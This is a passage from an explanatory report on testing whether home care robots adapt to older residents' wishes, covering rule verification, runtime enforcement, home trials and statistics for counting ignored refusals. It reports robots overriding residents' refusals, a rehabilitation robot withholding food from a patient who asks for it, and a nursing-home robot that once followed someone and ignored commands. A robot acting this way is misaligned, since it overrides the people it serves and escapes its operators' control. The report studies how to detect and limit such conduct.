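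The proof also depends on how the engineers model the person. Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016) did some of the earliest work of this kind on a home robot, the Care-O-bot from the ACCOMPANY project, in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*. They translated the robot's 31 default rules into a model of an afternoon and evening in a house at the University of Hertfordshire, with medication due at five o'clock, and verified four sample requirements.

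In this model, the person always accepted the robot's offer to watch television together, so the proof did not cover someone who would rather watch alone. The team later made the modelled person more realistic in three steps. They used a log of activities from real experiments, then let those activities happen in an unpredictable order, and finally let them overlap. The four requirements held each time, which makes the result more convincing, but each version still included only the behaviour that someone had thought to model.

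### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

Another approach is to check the rules continuously while the robot is in use. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a separate program that monitors conditions around the robot, identifies which rules apply and sends the robot instructions that override its plans. The researchers wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre, where it guides patients with diabetes through exercises and meals.

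The program chose the expected response in all 750 test cases, with an average delay of 76.1 milliseconds, which a patient wouldn't notice. The time needed to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it stayed short for rule sets as large as those in published projects. The tests used simulated conditions, so they didn't measure whether the robot could recognise a tired or injured patient. The team also demonstrated one rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot, but had not yet implemented time limits there, so the robot couldn't enforce R3.

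The 750 correct answers show that the program followed its own interpretation of the rules, but that interpretation can surprise a reader. One rule applies when a patient stops exercising. After a minute, the robot shows the next exercise. The rule then lists three exceptions:

1. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages him.
2. If it has already encouraged him, it asks what he would like to do.
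3. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The program applies an exception only if all the earlier ones also hold. The robot would therefore show the next exercise to a patient who completed every repetition but hurt his shoulder. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they expect the robot's other software to deal with severe problems. But as Calinescu and colleagues describe the language, one true exception is enough, so under the same rule the robot would call the nurse.

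Logicians have long disagreed about how to interpret "unless". De Sanctis and colleagues follow *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024), which translates each rule into a series of "if, then" statements. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) warns that treating "unless" as "or", as some earlier work did, creates inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions. An installer can't be expected to follow this debate, but she can ask the supplier what the robot would do in a few awkward combinations of conditions, such as when a patient is hurt but has finished the set.

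A robot that reliably enforces its rules will also enforce bad ones. If a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the rehabilitation robot explains why he can't eat yet, unless his blood sugar is low. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that this compromises the patient's dignity and autonomy. It may be acceptable for someone who has agreed to a strict programme, but in Louis's kitchen it would mean withholding help from a competent adult who wants a biscuit.

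Four academics who had published on SLEEC methods reviewed these rules. They disagreed about a clause that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought it protected the patient's autonomy, while another argued that it merely followed the law. The team accepted the legal reading. The robot would behave the same way under either reading, but the reason could matter later if somebody proposes an exception that the law allows but the patient would strongly oppose.

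### Checking a learned rule before it takes effect

A proof completed before installation doesn't cover what the robot learns afterwards. De Sanctis and colleagues' program can load new rules while the robot is running, but Calinescu and colleagues say that keeping the original guarantees as rules change is still an open problem. Existing tools could still screen many learned rules before the robot acts on them. The procedure below is a proposal that nobody has tested in homes. It assumes that the people with authority have already set the fixed limits and stored them as explicit rules.

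1. **Write the new behaviour as a rule.** The robot records what it has learned in the same language as the limits, along with who taught it and the evidence.
2. **Reject any change to a fixed limit.** If the rule would alter a dose, a recording setting or who receives information, the robot discards it. It may suggest a review to the person who controls that limit.
3. **Test a copy of the whole set for conflicts.** Two learned rules might each be compatible with the limits but not with each other. If a learned rule conflicts with a limit, the limit stays and the learned rule goes.
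4. **Check that essential functions still work.** The robot must still be able to call about a fire and obey the stop command, for example.
5. **Repeat the insufficiency check if the rule replaces or loosens an old one.** Simply adding a rule can't permit behaviour that the others already ruled out, because every rule narrows what the robot may do. Removing one can.
6. **Show the rule to the resident.** The robot explains it in plain words, starts using it only if she accepts it, and keeps the previous set so that she can go back.

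Suppose Louis grumbles whenever the robot speaks at night, and it learns this rule:

when NightStarts then not Speak within 10 hours

It looks harmless. But a fixed limit requires the robot to ask Louis whether he is hurt after a fall:

when HumanOnFloor then Speak within 1 minute

If night starts at ten and Louis falls at two, the robot has to speak by one minute past two but also stay silent until eight. The third step would detect this conflict and reject the rule. As with the emergency calls, the remedy is to separate two things covered by the same word, here routine remarks and questions about a fall. The robot could propose a ban on routine remarks alone, so it could still ask about a fall.

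The robot should also time its explanations carefully. A sample rule in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) requires a system to explain an adaptation within two minutes of making it. Under that rule, a robot that revised its rules at three in the morning would have to wake Louis to explain the change. It should run the checks overnight, when they disturb nobody, and wait until he is up before asking him to accept the result.

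LEGOS-SLEEC took 30 seconds to check ALMI's 39 rules, so a nightly check seems practical for a set of that size. But rules that pass may still conflict, because Feng and colleagues' method detects only some of the conflicts that depend on the situation, and leaves out a class in which no single response is directly blocked. The check also doesn't show whether Louis wants a quiet night, which requires trials with people.

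Some of what a robot learns can't be written as a rule. A neural network that has learned how firmly to hold Louis's arm stores that skill in millions of numbers, and no one can rewrite them as a "when" and a "then". Separate software should limit such a skill during use, in this case by capping the force of the robot's grip whatever the network has learned.

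## Testing adaptation in real homes

Formal checks can't show whether Louis's robot is right about what he wants. That takes trials with people in their own homes. Researchers have run dozens of these, but most asked whether residents liked the robot, found it useful and kept using it. A robot could do well on all three measures while following the wrong person's wishes.

### What home trials have found

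*The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of social robots in real homes. The robots stayed for between two days and four years, but few studies lasted more than three months. Most had fewer than 20 participants, and only five were randomised controlled trials. Usefulness was the most commonly reported factor encouraging people to use a robot, in 36 studies, and poor performance was the most common obstacle, in 23. Seven studies reported that a robot's ability to learn and adapt encouraged use, and six reported the same of a sense of control over the robot. These figures show how many studies mentioned a factor, not how much it mattered. The review's list of factors has no category for robots that ignored a refusal.

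Residents may also use a robot without wanting it. In 11 studies, relatives and other people encouraged residents to use the robot by showing interest, nudging or guiding them, which the review counts as a benefit. But a woman may switch on her robot every day to please a daughter who keeps asking about it. In five studies, taking part affected how people treated the robot, for instance by making them feel obliged to use it.

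The Hobbit trials gave residents more freedom than most trials do. Hobbit, a wheeled robot with one arm, spent three weeks with each of 18 older people who lived alone in Austria, Greece and Sweden, 372 days in all. It navigated on its own, and residents chose how and when to use it. They could set their own reminders, sometimes with help. They most valued its ability to pick things up from the floor, although this worked without difficulty on only 18 per cent of days. Their scores on a questionnaire about confidence in avoiding falls did not improve.

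Hobbit's developers later recommended a physical "cancel" button that residents could use to stop the robot from a distance. The robot had recorded every interaction, so the researchers might have been able to count ignored refusals, but they were assessing usability, acceptance and affordability. Bajones (2023), one of the developers, concluded in the thesis *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* that adapting service robots to individual users' needs and preferences remained a challenge.

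A trial in Naples adapted a robot to individual patients, but mostly on the advice of clinicians. Di Napoli, Ercolano and Rossi (2022), in *Personalized home-care support for the elderly*, placed a Sanbot Elf robot with seven patients with memory problems for 11 to 25 days each. Neurologists supplied each patient's routine, medicines and level of impairment, and psychologists tested their personalities. The robot came closest to patients who scored high on openness and low on neuroticism. If a reminder failed, the robot repeated it every five minutes for someone with moderate impairment, or every ten if that person also scored high on neuroticism. For someone without dementia, it waited 15 minutes, or 30 if they scored high on neuroticism. The robot could also postpone an activity if the patient was out, or keep further away if they seemed to be in a bad mood, but it did not learn from their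 choices.

To help with medicines, the robot asked whether the patient had taken a tablet. If the patient said no, it gave a reminder and asked again later. It repeated this until the patient said yes or time ran out, in which case it alerted a carer. Four of the seven patients needed several reminders. Di Napoli and colleagues attributed this to differences in memory and in help from relatives, which is plausible. But the robot treated a patient who had decided against a tablet like one who had forgotten it, and either could stop the reminders by saying yes. Its log of answers is therefore poor evidence of what patients took or wanted.

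Each patient also rated the robot every day by choosing a sad, neutral or happy face. Five of the seven averaged better than neutral, and the two who didn't were the most familiar with technology. The trial required family support, which excluded 20 of the 40 patients approached.

### Robots that carers set up

Tessa is a talking robot that looks like a flowerpot and can't move. In a Norwegian trial, it worked with infrared and door sensors that learned each resident's usual pattern of activity. For *The social dimension of domesticating technology*, Søraa, Nyvoll and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight residents, ten informal carers and three care workers. The residents were aged 66 to 89 and lived alone with mild or moderate cognitive impairment. Carers, usually close relatives, used a password-protected website to set goals for them, such as eating breakfast at a regular time. Tessa reminded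 residents of each goal up to twice, and praised them if the sensors suggested that they had achieved it. The carers could follow the results in an app.

One resident began to eat breakfast regularly and became healthier, though other things may have helped. Another responded to breakfast reminders with "I'll eat when I'm hungry." A third, told to clean the kitchen counter, said, "We'll see about that…" Søraa and colleagues discuss these replies mainly as a lack of motivation, but they could also be refusals. A system that scores residents on goals other people chose will record a decision to eat later as a failure.

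The sensors couldn't always show what had happened, either. The refrigerator sensor detected that somebody had opened the door, but not who it was or whether they took out any food. When another sensor suggested that a parent had gone out at two in the morning, the family blamed the equipment and joked about a romantic admirer. Technicians found no fault with the sensors, so the parent may really have gone out.

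Carers seem to have benefited most. One, given the name Sasha in the study, checked the app first thing in the morning and last thing at night, worried less and felt able to leave the house in the evening. But this doesn't show that Sasha's parent wanted the arrangement. Residents might have found it hard to object, because the researchers interviewed them with a carer present.

The Guardian project gave carers a similar role. In late 2022, it put a small tabletop robot called Misty in homes in Italy for six weeks and in Switzerland and the Netherlands for up to two weeks. *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* (Hofstede, Askari and colleagues, 2025) reports on 90 older people, relatives and care workers, nine of whom only took part in focus groups. The researchers entered reminders after consulting the carers. Residents could adjust the robot's voice and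 put it into a sleep mode, but they couldn't set their own reminders, and some felt less in control as a result. The robot didn't learn anything by itself, but in the Netherlands the researchers wrote messages about residents' interests, such as their favourite sports teams, and residents there seemed more enthusiastic about the messages.

Residents mostly disagreed that the robot influenced them, with average scores between 1.8 and 3.6 out of 7. Yet they said they always followed its reminders. One explained that she had been planning to do those things anyway. Others may have been telling the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The sleep mode made residents feel more in control. Recording how often they used it, and whether the robot then stayed quiet, would have been an easy way to measure refusals, but Hofstede and colleagues relied on interviews and eleven rating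 questions.

Some households seek out a robot themselves. Brenda Marquis, who uses a motorised wheelchair, lives in New Hampshire with her husband Brian, who has dementia and a brain injury. She couldn't find enough home care for the two of them, so she wrote to a robotics professor at a nearby university. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes the Stretch 4 robot that the professor's laboratory now runs in their flat. Several times a day, it rolls into the living room and asks Brian, "Do you want to exercise now? Please answer yes or no." If he agrees, it plays a workout video on its screen. It also reminds him to eat lunch and drink water.

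A yes-or-no question makes a refusal easy to recognise and count, as long as Brian can understand the question. In the scene ABC News describes, he says yes. To judge whether the robot respects his wishes, someone would need to record what it does when he says no and how soon it asks again.

A robot that seems to act on its own may also need a lot of human help. Ramirez-Nethersole (2026), in *Placing a Robot*, followed a wheeled robot called Temi for its first seven weeks in a nursing home near Barcelona, where 30 residents took part. The engineers spent most of an afternoon mapping the dining room, and the furniture then had to stay where it was. One care worker remotely typed some of what the robot said, dealt with its frequent faults and rephrased questions so that it could answer them. The robot apparently did nothing when she was busy.

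One morning, the care worker switched the robot on and left it alone. Within minutes, a colleague called her back because it was following somebody around the room and ignoring commands. Staff also stopped using it in the weekly music session, because the organiser had to stay beside it and could no longer hold residents' hands. By the end, it spent most of its time switched off at the back of the room. A household testing a robot should therefore record how much help the robot gets, because if a daughter corrects it every evening, a good result is partly due to her work.

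The table shows what each robot adapted to and whether anyone counted overrides.

| Trial | What the robot adapted to | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbit | Residents' choice of tasks and settings, and objects they taught it | No count |
| Di Napoli and colleagues | Clinicians' profiles, and the patient's mood and presence | No count; a "no" led to another reminder |
| Søraa and colleagues | Carers' goals, checked against sensor data | No count; apparent refusals came up in interviews |
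| Hofstede and colleagues | Carers' reminders, and residents' choice of voice | No count |
| ABC News | Brian's answer each time it offers exercise | A news story, so no count |
| Ramirez-Nethersole | Adjustments by engineers and staff | No count, though it once ignored commands |

These robots learned very little from residents, so the trials can't show how well learning works in a home. A robot meant to learn a great deal, like Louis's, needs a different kind of test.

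### What counts as correct

A robot has adapted correctly if its behaviour matches the resident's considered wish. This is what she says, in private, that she wants once she knows the alternatives and their consequences and has had time to think. A tester could ask her twice, a week or more apart, and count only the answers she repeats. This standard applies to decisions about her own life. In a room that a couple share, the robot has adapted correctly if it follows what they have agreed.

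Two easier standards, agreement with past behaviour and family satisfaction, can both miss what the resident wants. The robot can score its agreement with past behaviour every night, but, as with Louis's bedtime, it can predict what someone does without knowing what he wants. Relatives answer questionnaires readily and often chose the robot, but they may be most satisfied when it reports everything. Their views are worth recording, but separately from the resident's and without averaging the two.

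Even a wish that a resident has thought over can be one that the robot created. The tester should therefore repeat the questions from the interview held before the robot arrived, and compare the old answers, the new answers and the robot's current rules. If Marie's answers have stayed the same but the rules have changed, the robot has drifted from what she wants. If both have changed, the tester needs to know which changed first, because a robot that began bringing her water before she stopped wanting to fetch it herself may have produced the wish it now satisfies. If she agrees, stopping that help for a few weeks would show whether she still prefers it.

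### Four checks on what the robot has learned

Nobody has tried the following checks together in homes. The resident should agree to them first, and someone who neither sells the robot nor set it up should run them.

The tester can start by recording, say, 40 of the resident's choices about meals, lighting and where things go, and keeping them out of the robot's training data. The robot then predicts each one. The overall score can be misleading because most choices are easy to predict. If the resident's habit matches what she wants in 32 of the 40 cases, a robot that copies her habits will score 80 per cent while getting the other eight wrong. The tester should score those eight cases separately, and do the same for any in which the resident and a relative want different things. The tester should also measure how often the resident repeats her own choices. If she does so only 85 per cent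 of the time, a robot that matches her choices 85 per cent of the time may be doing as well as possible.

Next, the resident reviews the robot's learned rules in private and says whether each one is right, wrong or something the robot should not know. People tend to agree with confident statements, so the tester should mix in some invented rules and warn her that a few are false. If she accepts three out of five false rules, her approval of the learned ones is weak evidence that they are right, and the tester should switch to showing her what the robot would do.

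The third check changes only who gives an instruction. Louis, a daughter-in-law and a visitor each tell the robot, in the same words, to put the cups on the lower shelf. It should obey all three. Then each tells it to turn off the fall alert for the evening, and it should obey only Louis. The tester should repeat the requests in a different order and through different channels, such as speech and text messages, because language models can give more weight to whichever instruction comes first.

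Finally, the resident reverses a preference and the tester times how long the robot takes to adapt. When Louis says, "From now on, put my mug on the shelf," the robot should comply that evening. If he just starts putting it there himself, the delay depends on how the robot learns. In the Bayes' rule calculation for his mug, each evening on the shelf cancels one by the kettle. After 90 evenings by the kettle, a robot that kept every observation would need 91 evenings on the shelf before it switched. One that considered only the past seven days would need four. A resident could reasonably expect an unspoken change to take effect within about a week. The tester should check again a month later, since some systems return to the old preference.

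If the robot fails a check, it should stop learning about that matter and return to the last setting that the resident approved.

### Testing values with a few questions

Older people won't sit through hundreds of test questions, so it helps to know which ones reveal most. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) treats this as a mathematical problem. It takes a person's reward function as the correct answer. A robot is "ε-value aligned" if, from every starting situation s,

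V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε

V*(s) is the highest total reward possible from situation s, according to the person's own scoring. V(s) is the reward that the robot's behaviour would achieve. The robot may fall short of the best possible result by at most ε. The aim is to find the smallest test that separates aligned robots from misaligned ones while keeping errors within set limits, including the chance that a misaligned robot passes. If ε and that chance are both zero, the test must be exact.

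The tester can ask the robot what score it gives an outcome (a reward query), how much reward it expects from a given situation onward (a value query), which of two courses of events it ranks higher (a preference query), or what it would do (an action query).

A few well-chosen tests can be enough if the robot is rational, meaning that it always acts to get the most reward by its own scoring. Suppose Louis doesn't mind the robot vacuuming until eight in the evening, when he starts playing poker. The tester could check whether it vacuums at five to eight and at five past. If it vacuums only at the earlier time, and its decision depends on a single cut-off time, the cut-off must fall within those ten minutes, and the tester can predict what the robot will do outside them. A hundred tests at noon and midnight would leave the cut-off almost anywhere in between.

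The two-question method depends largely on the assumption that the robot is rational. A robot run by a neural network may have no single cut-off. It might vacuum at half past nine because a daughter-in-law is due to visit, and the two questions would miss this. A home test should therefore add random situations to the carefully chosen ones. It should also use action queries on the physical robot wherever possible, because the models in the RobotValues test often recognised a value without acting on it.

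The method also needs a correct answer to compare the robot with. *Value Alignment Verification* includes a version for people who can judge behaviour but can't write down their values as a formula. That suits Louis better, but it still assumes his judgement is correct. If his daughter-in-law is in the room and he answers to please her, a robot that has learned her wishes will pass.

### Counting refusals

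None of these checks shows how often the robot ignores a refusal in daily life, so a tester has to count the overrides. Before starting, the tester defines precisely what counts as one. The definition might include continuing after a clear no, repeating a reminder that the resident has silenced, and passing information to someone she has said not to tell.

Suppose the household wants to be 95 per cent confident that the robot overrides fewer than 1 per cent of refusals. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the robot would respect each refusal with a probability of 0.99, and the chance of n refusals in a row without an override would be 0.99ⁿ. The household needs that chance to be 5 per cent or less:

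0.99²⁹⁸ = 0.0500 (just over 5 per cent)

0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495

Passing the test takes 299 refusals without an override. At two refusals a day, that is about five months. A test that allowed one override would need 473 refusals, or nearly eight months. The tester has to choose between these tests in advance, because extending the count after each override gives a robot that overrides residents too often extra chances to pass.

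Even a good robot can fail this test. One that overrides only 0.5 per cent of refusals, half the permitted rate, has a 22 per cent chance of going through 299 refusals without overriding one. A robot that overrides 0.1 per cent has a 74 per cent chance. A single override is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the robot has missed the standard. The standard is not especially strict, since a robot refused twice a day could override about seven refusals a year and still meet it.

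The calculation assumes that refusals are independent and that the chance of an override is the same each time. Neither is likely to be true in a home. If Marie refuses the same walk every morning, 299 refusals mostly show that the robot can handle that particular refusal. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the count by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of refusals in each cluster and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 299 refusals count as about 54 independent ones.

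The most important refusals are also the rarest. If a robot overrides none of n refusals, its true override rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95 per cent confidence.

| Refusals, none overridden | Where they might come from | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One day between nightly updates | 78% |
| 9 | Five months of refusing to be lifted | 28% |
| 50 | A year of Louis's falls, if he refused help every time | 5.8% |
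| 54 | 299 refusals in clusters of ten | 5.4% |
| 60 | One month between software updates | 4.9% |
| 299 | Five months of varied refusals | 1.0% |

It would take nearly six years for Louis to fall and refuse help 299 times. No household should wait that long, so physical help and fall alerts have to depend on fixed limits, formal checks and rehearsals in which a tester lies on a mat and refuses help.

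Every update to the model weakens the result, because the 299 refusals tested the old version. If the manufacturer updates the robot monthly, each version receives only about 60 refusals before the next one replaces it. A robot that revises its own rules every night has the same problem on a smaller scale. The best remedy is to handle refusals in separate software that neither learning nor routine updates can change. Evidence about that software still applies after an update, as long as the parts that feed it, such as speech recognition, also stay the same. If an update changes the software or those parts, the tester can run 30 scripted refusals. Passing all 30 rules out only failure rates above 9.5 per cent, but the test would catch a robot that had stopped responding to refusals altogether.

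### More homes and simulated people

Thirty homes with two refusals a day each would produce 300 refusals in five days. A manufacturer can pool these results to test each version quickly, which no single household can do. But the pooled rate of ignored refusals can hide the homes where the robot does worst. If the robot ignored one in five refusals from people with slurred speech and none from anyone else, and people with slurred speech made one in twenty of all refusals, the overall rate would be 1 per cent.

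When results are pooled across homes, the number of homes also limits what the evidence can show. If a trial finds no problem in thirty homes, nearly one home in ten could still have one, by the same formula with homes in place of refusals. The manufacturer should report results separately for groups such as people with speech or hearing difficulties, recruit enough of them for those results to be useful, and publish the result for the worst home as well as the average. The households in the sample should also resemble those of the buyers. The Naples trial excluded homes with stairs, pets or deep carpets, so even a perfect record there would be weak evidence of how the robot would perform in a house with stairs and a dog.

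Simulated users are cheaper still. A language model can play a resident who refuses lunch in a thousand different ways overnight, and developers can use it to find faults before a robot meets anyone. But these simulated refusals can't count towards the 299. The simulated resident speaks clearly, and is unlikely to mutter "We'll see about that" and turn the television up unless a developer has included that behaviour. Her refusals also come from the same kind of model that may be controlling the robot, so the two may share blind spots. Developers can improve the simulation with recordings from consenting residents, then check whether it predicts the failures that occur in homes whose recordings they didn't use.

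### What the logs miss and what they reveal

Refusals are easy to count from the robot's own log, but the log omits those the robot failed to notice, which are also the ones it is most likely to override. If a resident refuses 300 times and the robot notices and respects 285 of those refusals, its log will show no overrides, even though it missed 5 per cent of her refusals.

The tester therefore needs a second record. The resident could press a button on a wristband whenever the robot carries on after she has said no, or a visiting tester could refuse a known number of times and compare that number with the log. Complaints are also useful, including offhand ones to a neighbour or nurse, as are actions such as covering the camera, shutting the robot in another room or unplugging it. A lack of complaints means little if the resident doesn't know where to send them, or if they go to the relative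 who set up the robot.

A complete log would also describe someone's private life in detail. Louis's log would record when he fell, when he played poker, and how often he argued with his family about either. Researchers have already collected less evidence to avoid this kind of intrusion. Di Napoli and colleagues made no video recordings in patients' homes, and Hofstede and colleagues took notes during interviews instead of recording them.

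For the refusal count, the robot needs to store only the type of request, whether the resident refused and what it did next. It doesn't need her words, and the date can be approximate. The entries can stay on the robot, which sends only the totals to the tester. The resident should be able to read and delete entries, but the robot should count the deletions so that nobody mistakes a log with gaps for a complete one. Short entries make it harder to work out why an override happened, so after an override the robot can ask her permission to keep more detail about it.

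### Residents who cannot report

Someone with advanced dementia or severe speech loss may be unable to review rules or press a button at the right time. Relatives often answer for them, as they did for most of the residents in the Tessa trial, who tended to speak only briefly. But the relative may also have chosen the robot's goals, and would then be evaluating their own choices.

In these cases, a tester can learn more from residents' behaviour than from a questionnaire. One resident in the Tessa trial, Alex, who had lifelong cognitive impairment, became worried that the researchers had come to take the robot away, which is fairly good evidence that Alex wanted to keep it. Another resident unplugged the system several times. Søraa and colleagues connect this with forgetfulness and with Norwegian advice to unplug unused appliances. They may be right, but it could also have been the clearest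 refusal that person was able to give. A tester should record it as a possible refusal, then check whether the unplugging happens more often after certain reminders.

The tester can also measure how well a relative speaks for the resident. Most people who can't answer complicated questions can still make some choices, such as between two drinks or two pieces of music. The relative predicts 20 of these choices before the resident makes them. If the relative gets 14 right, when guessing would get about 10, nobody should treat the relative's word on harder questions as the resident's own. Two observers, at least one of whom did not help set up the robot, can separately note when the resident turns towards it, pushes it away or becomes upset. With the agreement of whoever has authority to decide, they can compare days with and without a particular kind of help.

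This evidence supports only the weaker claim that the resident showed no sign of objecting. The record would look the same if she had given up objecting. In such a home, the robot should learn only small, reversible things, such as which music calms her, and a named person should decide the rest and keep checking how she responds.
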